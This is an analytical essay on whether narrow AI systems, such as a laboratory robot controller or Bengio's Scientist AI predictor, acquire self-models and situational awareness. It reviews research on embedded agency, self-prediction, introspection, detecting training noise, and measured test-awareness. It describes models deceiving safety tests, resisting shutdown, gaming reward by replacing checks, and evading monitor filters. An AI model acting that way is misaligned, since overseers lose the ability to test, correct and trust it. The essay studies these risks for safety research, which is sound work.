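*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That can be true only of the risk that the predictor develops its own goals, because a murderer could do more harm with an accurate answer about a poison than with an inaccurate one. The announcement acknowledges that its argument leaves out misuse and is not an absolute guarantee.

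### Objections that Bengio and colleagues answer

Accuracy might itself become a goal. A system with that goal would have a reason to make the world more predictable, and then to protect itself so that it could continue. Bengio and colleagues reply that training scores the predictor only on fixed data, so changing the future would not improve its score. This reply is good for a single training run but less complete for a company that runs many. Managers who choose which predictors to keep based on how customers react are selecting for consequences, even if none of their training code does.

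A system with its own goals could also arise by chance inside the network. The paper again answers that such a system would have to make many coordinated errors, and that predictors with such errors are rare. This answer therefore depends on R and C and adds no separate protection.

Another worry is that the predictor might know things its answers don't reveal, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues think the Explainer helps, because it has to state its reasons in words and training penalises inconsistent reasons. They grant that the network could still hold beliefs it cannot put into words, but argue that such beliefs would become dangerous only by producing the coordinated errors the theorem covers.

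They also consider a doubt about the split between claims and facts. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data are claims, so the predictor might have little practice with plain facts. Having to estimate whether each claim is true gives it some practice, but they say testing is needed to find out whether that is enough.

A more practical objection is that useful AI has to act, for example by running experiments or searching databases. Bengio and colleagues would leave these actions to the scaffold or to people. The predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative, and a chemist could run it. But if developers trained the predictor on the results of its own actions, the safety argument would no longer apply.

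### When a classifier becomes an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no such preference. In a comment on an online summary of the paper, Raymond D replied that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. Playing whichever move it rates highest turns the classifier into a chess player without changing the model. The laboratory arm could work the same way, with a predictor estimating the yield of every available procedure and a few lines of code carrying out the one with the highest estimate.

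Another commenter went further, arguing that an AI is an agent if people act on its advice at all. A defender of the proposal answered that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs for their effects, so it has a reason to change them if people plan to respond differently. An oracle selects its answers for truth, which doesn't depend on what people do with them, except in self-fulfilling forecasts. In the chess case, if the owner decided to always play the lowest-rated move, an honest classifier would still give the same ratings, but an agent trying to win would rate the best move lowest.

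That distinction is useful, but it applies only to the model. The chess program as a whole still plays to win, and an arm that always runs the highest-yielding procedure still pursues yield. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent. People could at least read its goals, but that would not necessarily make them safe. A short instruction to maximise yield could do a lot of damage if the predictor were very capable and the guardrail missed something.

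Raymond D expected a sufficiently powerful system to form hypotheses about itself, which the 2026 design now allows. He also suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might, by analogy, start to deceive in the same way. Consequence-invariant training does not reward the model for deception, but it also does not prevent the model from learning how to deceive.

The defender thought the risk depended on the kind of training. At one extreme, a system trained over several years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent. At the other, developers score outputs directly and ignore their effects. Raymond D agreed that moving towards the second kind of training reduces agency, but he doubted that the safeguards would hold against superhuman abilities. Another commenter pointed out that less agentic training might need more computing power to reach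 the same ability, which might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion had measurements to settle this.

### What the view concedes and what it needs

This view is compatible with most of the argument that competence requires a self-model. Bengio and colleagues even train their predictor to account for its own influence.

The self-model they require is still limited. The scaffold's question about what would happen if the system published 0.5 already specifies the published answer, so the predictor doesn't have to guess it, just as a body model receives a motor command as input. But the scaffold evaluates each release against the background of the system's other answers, including later ones. The predictor needs a policy self-model to anticipate those answers and estimate the total effect. It may also gain situational awareness if it recognises itself as the predictor described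 in the question. The design doesn't require that recognition, but it has no measures to prevent it.

The view relies on evidence that training hasn't accidentally given the predictor a stake in outcomes, rather than on the predictor's ignorance. This evidence may be harder to get once the predictor knows its situation. A controller that knows nothing about retraining reveals a bad goal by acting on it, but a predictor with an accidental goal and full situational awareness could recognise a safety test, answer it honestly, and give false answers only in real use.

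Developers could try to combine the two precautions by training a disinterested predictor on chemistry alone. It would have little information about its own training and no reward for exploiting what it did learn. But its guardrail would have to estimate whether an answer might lead to someone getting hurt, and a predictor trained only on chemistry could not predict what people would do with the answer.

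## Whether a model of the body grows into a model of the agent

Everyone in this debate agrees that a robot arm that pours reagents needs a model of its body. Designers of domain-restricted AI hope that the arm's controller could go from pouring reagents to running a laboratory without learning much more about itself. Their critics expect self-knowledge to grow with competence. One way to test these expectations is to lengthen the arm's job in stages and ask at each stage which facts about the controller would improve the controller's forecasts.

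### A motion, a week and a year

The shortest job is a single pour lasting a few seconds. The controller chooses all its commands before it starts, so the only useful facts about itself are those in the body model, such as how well the arm grips wet glass.

Now suppose the job is a week of experiments with about two hundred decisions. On Monday the controller has to decide whether to start a long synthesis that will need a careful extraction on Friday. It hasn't chosen Friday's commands yet, so it can't feed them into its forecast. It has to average over the commands it might send. As before, s is the physical state, s′ the next state, u the command and h the controller's history:

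P(s′ | s, h) = Σᵤ P(u | s, h) × P(s′ | s, u)

The factor P(s′ | s, u) describes the arm and its surroundings. The second factor, P(u | s, h), is the probability that this controller will send command u, so it is a policy self-model. The controller's history matters only through the second factor.

Suppose a careful extraction yields a product worth 10 and a rushed one yields a product worth 2. On crowded Fridays the controller rushes 40% of the time, so the long synthesis is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average. A shorter synthesis that needs no extraction is worth 8. A controller that predicted it would always be careful would choose the long synthesis and do worse on average. To choose correctly, it needs information about its own habits, but not about whether training produced them.

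In the last stage the arm works for a year, during which engineers retrain it and may switch it off. In May it could stockpile an intermediate compound that only its current method uses. If retraining in June gives it another method, the stock is wasted. The risk of being switched off matters too. If that risk is 2% each week, a five-week experiment has about a 90% chance of finishing and a fifty-week experiment only 36%.

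Even these facts don't require situational awareness. The controller could represent retraining as a date on which its habits change, and a switch-off as a kind of power cut. The more dangerous fact, which the safety case has to exclude, is that the controller's current results affect what it will become. This fact becomes useful when the engineers' decisions depend on the arm's results. If they retrain the arm whenever its weekly yield falls below some threshold, yields in May help to predict commands in July, and a controller that used this link would be representing that fact.

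How much the arm needs to know about itself depends mostly on how long the job lasts and how engineers manage the arm. Even a very difficult pour needs only a body model, but an easy job that runs across several retrainings may reward a much broader self-model. If every job ended before the next retraining, the arm would gain nothing by predicting that retraining.

### Computing a choice and forecasting it

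Some planners could settle Friday's choice on Monday. They would start with the last decision of the week and find the best command for every state the laboratory might be in. They would then work back to Monday one decision at a time, treating the later choices as known. The result is a table of what the planner will do in every situation. The planner has this information about its future choices because it has already made them.

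With 10,000 possible states, 12 possible commands and 200 decisions, the planner would have to evaluate 24 million combinations, which is easy for a computer. But a bench with 60 vials, each in one of four conditions, has 4⁶⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶. No computer could evaluate them all, so on Monday the planner has to estimate most of the choices it will make on Friday.

It could make that estimate without a separate model of itself. A value function trained on the arm's own record would assign about 6.8 to a half-finished long synthesis, because the record includes the rushed extractions. That number reflects both the controller's habits and the chemistry without separating them, much as the heater's running total combined the effects of a weak cooler and a heat leak.

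If retraining produces a controller that never rushes, the synthesis is worth 10 and the old value is wrong. New experience could correct it, but to correct it in advance, the arm would need information about how much of the old value came from its own habits.

More computing power would help a planner with the week but only partly with the year. With unlimited computing power, it could work out what it would choose in July if it stayed the same, but to forecast what a retrained network would choose, it would also need information about the retraining.

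### Embedded agency and the anvil problem

An agent that forecasts its own retraining treats itself as a part of the world that can change. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term "embedded agency" to describe an agent that is part of the environment it reasons about. Standard reinforcement learning theory instead treats the agent and its policy as separate from the world it acts on.

The best-known decoupled agent is AIXI, an idealised design that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment receives AIXI's actions and returns observations, and AIXI itself is outside all of them.

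The anvil problem is a consequence of this arrangement. Suppose an anvil hangs by a rope over the computer running AIXI, and AIXI controls a robot that could cut the rope. Even if AIXI has learned that anvils crush computers, on the usual account of the problem its hypotheses describe only what it will observe after each action, and they always allow for another action. It could predict that its camera will go dark, but not that it will stop choosing actions. It might therefore cut the rope for a small reward.

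A body model has the same gap. It can represent a crushed arm, since a command would then produce no movement, but not a crushed controller, because it needs a command as input. Engineers could add "no command" as an input, and the model could learn that an unattended reaction overheats. But the arm would still need an estimate of how likely that input was, which depends on P(u | s, h).

Engineers could also penalise the arm for swinging anything heavy near its computer. It would then avoid the anvil without representing its own destruction. This works for hazards that the engineers foresee. It may also suit a designer who doesn't want the arm to resist being switched off, since an arm that cannot represent a switch-off has no reason to prevent one. But the same arm would start fifty-week experiments without allowing for the chance that it will be destroyed or switched off before they finish.

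### Why a world model needs inputs

Michael Cohen and Hutter argue that a competent agent cannot completely give up the boundary between itself and the world, although the anvil problem might suggest that it must. Their 2025 paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examines several arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One of these, which they trace to Yudkowsky, concerns a part of the AI that decides where to direct its attention. This part has the goal of making accurate predictions, and it supposedly realises that taking control of the world would help.

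That conclusion requires the part to understand that its choices affect the Earth. A defender of the argument might say that the part would learn this automatically, because it needs a detailed model of the Earth to predict people, and the Earth contains the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that the Earth contains only the choices the computer actually makes. An agent has to compare choices it might make, so, in their words, "World-models can and must have inputs and outputs." The model needs a place to insert a hypothetical action and a place to read off the result, and nothing in the physics of the modelled world determines where these are.

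Two models would fit the attention-directing part's past experience. In the first, its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. In the second, they change the state of a particular computer on Earth, which could affect everything nearby. Engineers build computers so that unfinished calculations don't affect anything outside, so the part's past experience includes no such effect. The second model therefore needs an additional link that has never improved a prediction, and Cohen and Hutter expect the AI to prefer the first, simpler model.

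This is a good answer to the idea that enough knowledge of the world automatically includes knowledge of oneself. It is also a reason to stop at the body model when the arm's job is a single pour. The arm's model needs an input for commands, but adding the location of the controller's computer would complicate it without making it more accurate.

But the argument depends on the system's choices having no visible effects outside its own computation, and the arm's choices constantly have such effects. Over a year, outside events such as retraining and power cuts also affect the controller. A model that leaves out these events will make mistakes, so its simplicity is no longer an advantage.

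The need for inputs doesn't rule out predicting the agent's own actions, either. Cohen and Hutter mention that a world model could output both actions and observations. The agent would then evaluate an action using the observations the model predicts given that action.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents that work this way. Hutter is one of the authors. Their agent considers many possible "universes", each of which describes the environment and the agent together, including how the agent learns. If x is everything that has happened so far, a the agent's next action and e its next observation, the joint prediction divides into two parts:

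P(a, e | x) = P(a | x) × P(e | x, a)

P(a | x) is the agent's model of its own actions, and P(e | x, a) is its model of the environment. A decoupled agent needs only the environment model. The embedded agent derives both models from the same beliefs about which universe it is in, so evidence about its own behaviour can change its beliefs about the environment.

This is most useful when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose two laboratory arms run copies of the same controller and each has to decide whether to share a centrifuge. If both share it, each gets three useful hours. If both try to keep it, they obstruct each other and get one hour each. If only one shares, that arm gets nothing and the other gets five hours.

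A decoupled arm treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other shares with probability q, then sharing yields an average of 3q hours and keeping yields 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is always more. Both arms therefore try to keep the centrifuge and get one hour each. An embedded arm could take into account that copies usually choose alike. If their choices match 90% of the time, sharing yields an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 hours and keeping yields 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so both arms share.

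The embedded arm follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the centrifuge, because one arm's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for embedded agents, but philosophers still disagree about it.

The theory is also relevant to the year-long job. Each universe includes the agent's learning process, so the agent can be uncertain about how it will change and can learn more from evidence. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge to the truth even when the future differs from the past. In principle, such an agent could learn to forecast its retraining. But the split doesn't solve the anvil problem by itself, because the model also needs a way to represent that the agent's actions will stop.

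These agents are idealised, and the most general version of the theory considers every computable universe. The theory doesn't show that an arm surrounded only by flasks would gain much from a self-model, because flasks don't predict what the arm will do. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents built on language models also predict actions and observations with a single model. These agents therefore already have the basic structure that a self-model could develop from.

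### Whether language models can predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a language model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In one task, the model predicted the second character of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of countries. In another, it predicted whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then gave it the question itself in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

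Before any special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement could have come just from studying the examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour in a further experiment without training it on new self-predictions, its predictions about itself shifted to match.

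The likely explanation is that a model can begin to work out its answer internally and then report a property of that answer, such as its second character. A system that predicts itself this way uses itself as the model, so it may need very little extra to have a short-range policy self-model. But Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict long outputs, such as a story, and that the training didn't make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. A week of experiments is more like a story than a single character, so these results don't show that a controller could forecast Friday's choices on Monday.

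Researchers have also tested whether models can detect what is happening inside them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers added a pattern to a model's internal activity, such as the one associated with text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. It reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

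Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that such reports show a model monitoring its own internal states. They added trials that used only the prompt text to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway. The models may have noticed that something was unusual without tracking where it came from. Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted those labels at least as well.

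*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On its benchmark, frontier models had access to facts about their own policies that outside observers lacked, without specific training for it. The ability didn't transfer easily between models or tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and cites a study in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

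Whether any of this counts as introspection matters less for domain-restricted designs, because a controller can use a rough prediction of its own next choice without any inner sense of how it makes that choice. The evidence supports policy self-models over short ranges but is much weaker for the longer ranges at which the arm would need one.

### Recognising training from the inside

A system might recognise that it is in training without anyone describing training to it. Engineers sometimes train networks with dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, and turn it off when the network goes into use. A network that could detect dropout would have a clue about whether it was in training, regardless of its input.

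*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The LawZero researchers showed each model two sentences, applied dropout or random noise while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. Every model reached an accuracy of around 80% or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

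To check whether the disturbance drew the models towards the affected sentence whatever the question, the researchers asked easy questions about the content of the sentences, such as which one was about animals. For each model, they found a range of strengths at which it could detect the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly.

When the researchers showed only one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time when they had not. At the strongest setting, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Two Qwen models became more accurate at this as the disturbance grew stronger, both with the correct names and with synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter", but not with any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels. According to their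 technical manuals, none of the models had trained with either disturbance.

The experiment shows that a clue about training can come from inside a network. But detecting a disturbance falls far short of situational awareness, which requires knowing what the disturbance implies. The models could connect the disturbance with the word "dropout" only because they had learned the word from text. A chemistry controller with no such text could at most distinguish two unnamed conditions.

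Even that division could affect a system's behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model that can recognise training has an incentive to give the answer its trainers expect during training and the answer it considers best afterwards. A controller might learn that one internal condition accompanies correction and the other doesn't, and behave differently in each, without any concept of an engineer. We don't know whether ordinary training would produce this behaviour, because the experiment tested only recognition, not how models act on it.

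Earlier tests of training awareness used text. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, includes questions about whether a given prompt belongs to a training dataset. These questions test whether a model can apply facts about AI to its own situation, and a model can learn many of those facts from documents. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a system could acquire the knowledge without such documents.

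### Suspicion of being tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests found signs that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. A related problem is that a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use if the model suspects it is being tested.

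Anthropic has measured how often its models act on this suspicion. Its investigators searched readouts of the model's internal activity for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The measure leaves out cases in which a model suspected a test but did not act on it.

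cheema complains that Anthropic's report says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. For a designer who relies on ignorance, though, 43% is already bad news, because the awareness is affecting what the model does.

These figures can't show that competence alone produces situational awareness. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of text about language models, their training and their evaluation, and also train them to act as AI assistants, which gives them information about what they are. Models have become better at using this information as they have become more capable, so situational awareness would rise with capability whether it came from competence alone or from this information.

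To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare two models of similar ability, only one of which had learned from text about AI. If both came to suspect that they were being tested, competence would be the better explanation. Filtering the training data might make this comparison possible. Until then, the figures show that a competent system with plenty of information about AI will probably apply it to itself, which is a weaker conclusion than critics of domain-restricted AI need.

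### An incentive to build a self-model

The staged argument is also limited because it only identifies facts that would improve the arm's forecasts, and a learning system doesn't discover every useful fact. Steven Byrnes makes this distinction about animals. He thinks an animal that plans flexibly, such as an octopus, probably learns by prediction and therefore has an incentive to model itself, but he says that an incentive to capture a pattern doesn't guarantee that the animal will succeed.

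The size of the incentive matters. Suppose the arm makes 300,000 predictions between one retraining and the next, and that knowing about retraining would remove an error of 5 points from one of them. The average gain would be about 0.000017 points per prediction. A better model of wet glass might remove only 0.05 points from one prediction in a hundred, but its average gain would be 0.0005 points, about thirty times as large. Training that reduces average error would therefore favour the model of the glass much more strongly.

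Binder and colleagues' results fit this distinction. GPT-4o was very capable in most respects, but before special training it predicted its own behaviour no better than a simple guessing rule. Researchers later found frontier models that could predict their own behaviour without such training, so the ability's absence from one generation of models doesn't guarantee its absence from the next.

Byrnes's distinction is also a better safeguard for narrow systems than for general ones. A network that learns only from repeated examples might never see enough retrainings to model them, while a system that can reason about causes might be able to do so from a single maintenance notice. The second system might also have more reason to look for an explanation, because a mistake about retraining could waste a year-long experiment even if it barely changed the average prediction error.

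### Whether memory matters

Limiting the system's memory might remove some of the evidence from which it could learn about itself. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) lists greater situational awareness and deception among the risks of giving AI agents episodic memory, which is memory of particular events they took part in. DeChant wrote that most AI models of the time had little ability to record and later retrieve what they did.

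The arm's behavior over the year shows why memory could matter. A controller that remembered its own extractions could detect that it rushed them in May and did them carefully in July, after engineers visited in June. Without a record of its actions, it would have no sign that its habits had changed.

But a system can be situationally aware without remembering any event, as a fresh copy of Scientist AI might be. DeChant notes that knowing which city one was born in is usually semantic memory, meaning memory of facts, even though the fact is about oneself. A language model can know that it is a trained AI in the same way. It may also find clues in its input or, as the dropout experiment suggests, in its own internal activity. Removing episodic memory would therefore do little to stop a language model from learning about its situation, but it could remove one of the few ways for a controller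 that has never encountered text about AI to do so.

Removing it completely would also make the arm worse at its job, since a week of experiments requires a record of what is in each vial. DeChant proposes a less drastic approach, in which users can read, add or delete an agent's memories and detach them from the rest of the system, but the agent cannot edit them. He thinks an agent's own episodes may be easier to withhold from it than other kinds of information.

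In the laboratory, engineers could let the controller read a log of samples and yields but withhold the logs of its commands and of their own visits. But if retraining made the extractions more careful, the yields would improve from one day to the next with no recorded cause, and a controller good at explaining changes in yield might look for one.

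## Whether architecture can keep self-knowledge out

Withholding some logs limits what a controller can learn about itself. Engineers could also build the system so that most of this information never reaches the part that learns. For the laboratory arm, they might write a model of the arm's dynamics, or fit one to measurements, and give it to a planner that computes the motor commands. A separate general-purpose learner would choose the experiments. It would receive only task-level results, such as whether a vial reached the heater and what the reaction yielded, so it wouldn't need a body model.

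### Planning with a model that engineers supply

The part of this design that moves the arm already exists. In model predictive control, a program uses a model of the robot to plan a short way ahead, carries out only the start of the plan, measures the robot's new state, and plans again. If xₜ is the state at step t and uₜ is the command, each round of planning looks for the commands that minimise:

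ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_T, u_T), where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The function f is the engineers' model of the robot and its surroundings. The cost ℓ describes the task, for example as distance from a target plus energy used. One planner in *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) simulates 20 candidate command sequences, each lasting one second, and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, ran this kind of loop on four-legged robots and a full-sized humanoid. Their f was MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. The planner looked 0.35 seconds ahead for the four-legged robots, one of which walked on its hind legs, and updated its plan about 50 times a second. The model let the feet sink slightly into the floor and left out a delay of about 3 milliseconds in passing messages, but the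 robots coped with both errors. The program itself did not learn, so when the simulated feet slipped too much and the commands became jerky, the researchers changed a setting in the simulator.

Here f contains the body model. Each plan is also a very short policy self-model, because it lists the commands the planner expects to send over the next fraction of a second. Neither f nor the plan contains anything about training.

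The design does create work for engineers. Zhang and colleagues relied on motion-capture cameras to locate the robots, and they say the field still needs better tools for measuring how a robot's joints and contacts behave. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a planner could instead use dynamics learned from data. This would bring back learned body models but still keep them separate from the learner. The learner would also depend on the skills engineers had prepared for it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner of this type can't do tasks that need a skill missing from its library.

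### What still reaches the learner

Task-level results contain information about the arm. Suppose they include the hand's distance from its target when it released a vial. With an uncorrected delay of 3 milliseconds, a hand moving at half a metre per second misses by 1.5 millimetres, and one moving at a metre per second misses by 3 millimetres. Dividing the error by the speed gives the delay. *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (2026) deliberately uses such errors. Its network learned from about 20 minutes of recorded motion to predict how a robot would carry out a desired movement.

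Engineers could tell the learner only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, but it could still learn from the failure rate. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) describes using failure rates to identify worn bricks in an assembly task. If the arm fails 10 of 200 grips one week and 2 of 200 the next, the difference is probably not due to chance. The learner could infer that something had changed, but not whether engineers had replaced the gripper or retrained the planner.

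Hiding the failure rates would make the learner worse at its job. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a planner has to consider how likely a sequence of skills is to succeed, because a sequence that looks correct can still fail if the robot's joints can't reach far enough. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) counts the lack of feedback during execution as a key limitation of early planners built on language models, and later systems added such feedback. The planner in *FRAMES* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, receives the results of its earlier skills along with a monitor's verdicts and explanations. A learner could build a policy self-model from this record of the system's own choices and mistakes.

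The learner could also infer from the results that low yields lead to retraining. Engineers could remove that clue by retraining on fixed dates, but the learner might still notice that its habits kept shifting towards whatever had scored well.

If the learner is a general-purpose language model, moving the body model elsewhere also does nothing about the situational awareness it already has.

### Checking an agent's text for self-reference

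In 2023, a LessWrong contributor called blallo proposed a filter for such models in *Building selfless agents to avoid instrumental self-preservation*. The post cites Byrnes's self-unaware oracle as the only earlier work blallo had found. The aim is an agent that cannot understand that the computation producing it exists in the physical world, and so doesn't try to protect that computation.

Each time the language model writes a thought, a second call to the same model checks whether the text refers to the model itself. If it does, the software discards the thought and requests another. Using the same model for both jobs is meant to ensure that the checker is capable enough to find any reference the writer could hide.

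Some self-preserving thoughts would still pass, such as "Prevent internet outages," which could help keep the model running without mentioning it. The agent therefore can't write directly to its long-term memory. A separate call has to explain each action first, and the software drops the action if the explanation refers to the agent. The agent can add to its memory but never delete from it. After every action, another check searches the memory for self-references, and the software shuts the agent down if it finds one.

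blallo expects these repeated checks to catch earlier mistakes. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a particular reference, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row would be 12%. But the same model would be reading the same text each time, so a phrase that got past it once would probably do so again. The post reports no experiment.

The filter needs at least one extra call for every thought. If the checker rejected a fifth of all thoughts, the agent would need an average of 1.25 attempts and 1.25 checks for each one it kept, or 2.5 calls instead of one. blallo thinks the overhead would be negligible for an agent that already generates 100 solutions and votes on them, because it could take the most popular solution that passes. A commenter objected that agents benefit from thinking about their own thinking, which the filter would block. The arm's controller, for instance,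 couldn't write down that it tends to overestimate the yields of one family of compounds.

blallo concedes that the design doesn't suit agents embodied in cars or appliances, which often need to understand themselves, or agents that have to interact with several others. An adversary could destroy a selfless agent by making it refer to itself. Even someone trying to switch it off might have this effect, because the agent's notes about that person would have to mention the attempt. blallo recommends the design for programming and scientific research, possibly as a component that a larger embodied agent calls on and shields from outsiders. The agent might also build a second agent without the filter, and blallo had no solution to that.

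A filter on text can't rule out self-knowledge that the text doesn't express. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied models after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When asked, the models couldn't reliably report whether they had been quantized. A simple classifier given their text identified which of three precision levels had produced it just under 40% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. But a classifier that read the models' internal activity was right almost every time. After about 600 steps of extra training, the models could report their own precision, though not when they had been quantized by methods absent from that training. Before this training, the models showed no sign of using the information, so it wasn't yet a self-model, but a clean transcript would not have revealed that the information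 was there.

### Making absence of self a training goal

A later LessWrong post, *No-self as an alignment target*, proposes changing how a model represents itself. It would add "no-self", after the Buddhist doctrine of anatta, to the common training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The post argues that an AI can pursue power over a long period only if it is a coherent, persistent agent with persistent goals. It also argues that a model would not resist shutdown if it treated itself as ceasing to exist at the end of each reply and still ended its replies when appropriate.

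Testers could measure this by giving the model prompts designed to bring out a sense of self and counting how much text it produces before it stops. They could also ask about its self-image or check how consistent its persona stays across branches of a conversation. The post recommends testing complete systems that store information between conversations, since most language models at the time kept little from one to the next.

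The post proposes that models behave like personas that understand and accept their impermanence, which requires some knowledge of what they are. This is closer to removing an AI's stake in outcomes than to keeping it ignorant. One commenter objected that an agent with aims might resist permanent shutdown even if it didn't mind dying, because shutdown would stop it from achieving its aims. Another worried that training a model to have no self might make it think about itself more.

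### Deleting knowledge after training

Knowledge localization is meant to remove information from the model. Developers train the model to store its knowledge of a chosen subject in a small set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned, and then delete those parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia.

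The researchers reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change any parameter. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

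The researchers compared the localized model with two models trained on text filtered to leave out biology. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, the localized model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. But localization slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6%.

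The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge. The localized model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens (pieces of words) of biology text, to match a model that had never lost that knowledge. A model that had undergone a standard unlearning method after training needed only 50 steps.

Localization also works when some of the data is unlabelled. In a separate test, the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, then removed its Spanish. They had left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, but after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the parameters that already specialised in Spanish, so deleting those parameters also removed most of what the model had learned from it.

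Shilov and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards, but later work has extended the approach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language into separate removable modules. Their results were close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from finished models and moved hazardous knowledge into new modules. In one model, removing these modules cut accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general test by less than 3 points. Some of the knowledge remained in shared parts of the network, so they added a clean-up step. Further ordinary training then raised the biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with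 a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best rival method.

Training can also confine a habit to specific parts of a model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles that it could cheat on, for example by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. When a monitor detected cheating, they steered what the model learned from it into removable parameters. Before they deleted those parameters, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated, even in ways that the monitor couldn't detect.

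### Whether self-knowledge has a location

None of these experiments tried to remove self-knowledge. Developers could label documents about language models and their training, and localize that subject as they would biology. This might remove many of the facts that situational awareness depends on. But the system must also recognise that those facts apply to itself, and no set of documents contains that step. A policy self-model can also develop from the system's own behaviour on any subject.

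*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that self-knowledge may be spread across separate internal patterns. The researchers trained language models to make risky economic choices or write insecure code, then asked the models to describe their own tendencies. A very small addition to a single layer was enough for most answers to be accurate. When the researchers trained separate copies of one model on the two habits, the internal patterns behind the answers about risk and about code were almost unrelated. Removing the code pattern's contribution left at least 92% of the answers about risk accurate. A developer who found and deleted one pattern could therefore leave the others intact. The study compared only two tendencies, so it doesn't rule out a shared component for other kinds of self-knowledge,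 such as a model's knowledge that it is a trained AI.

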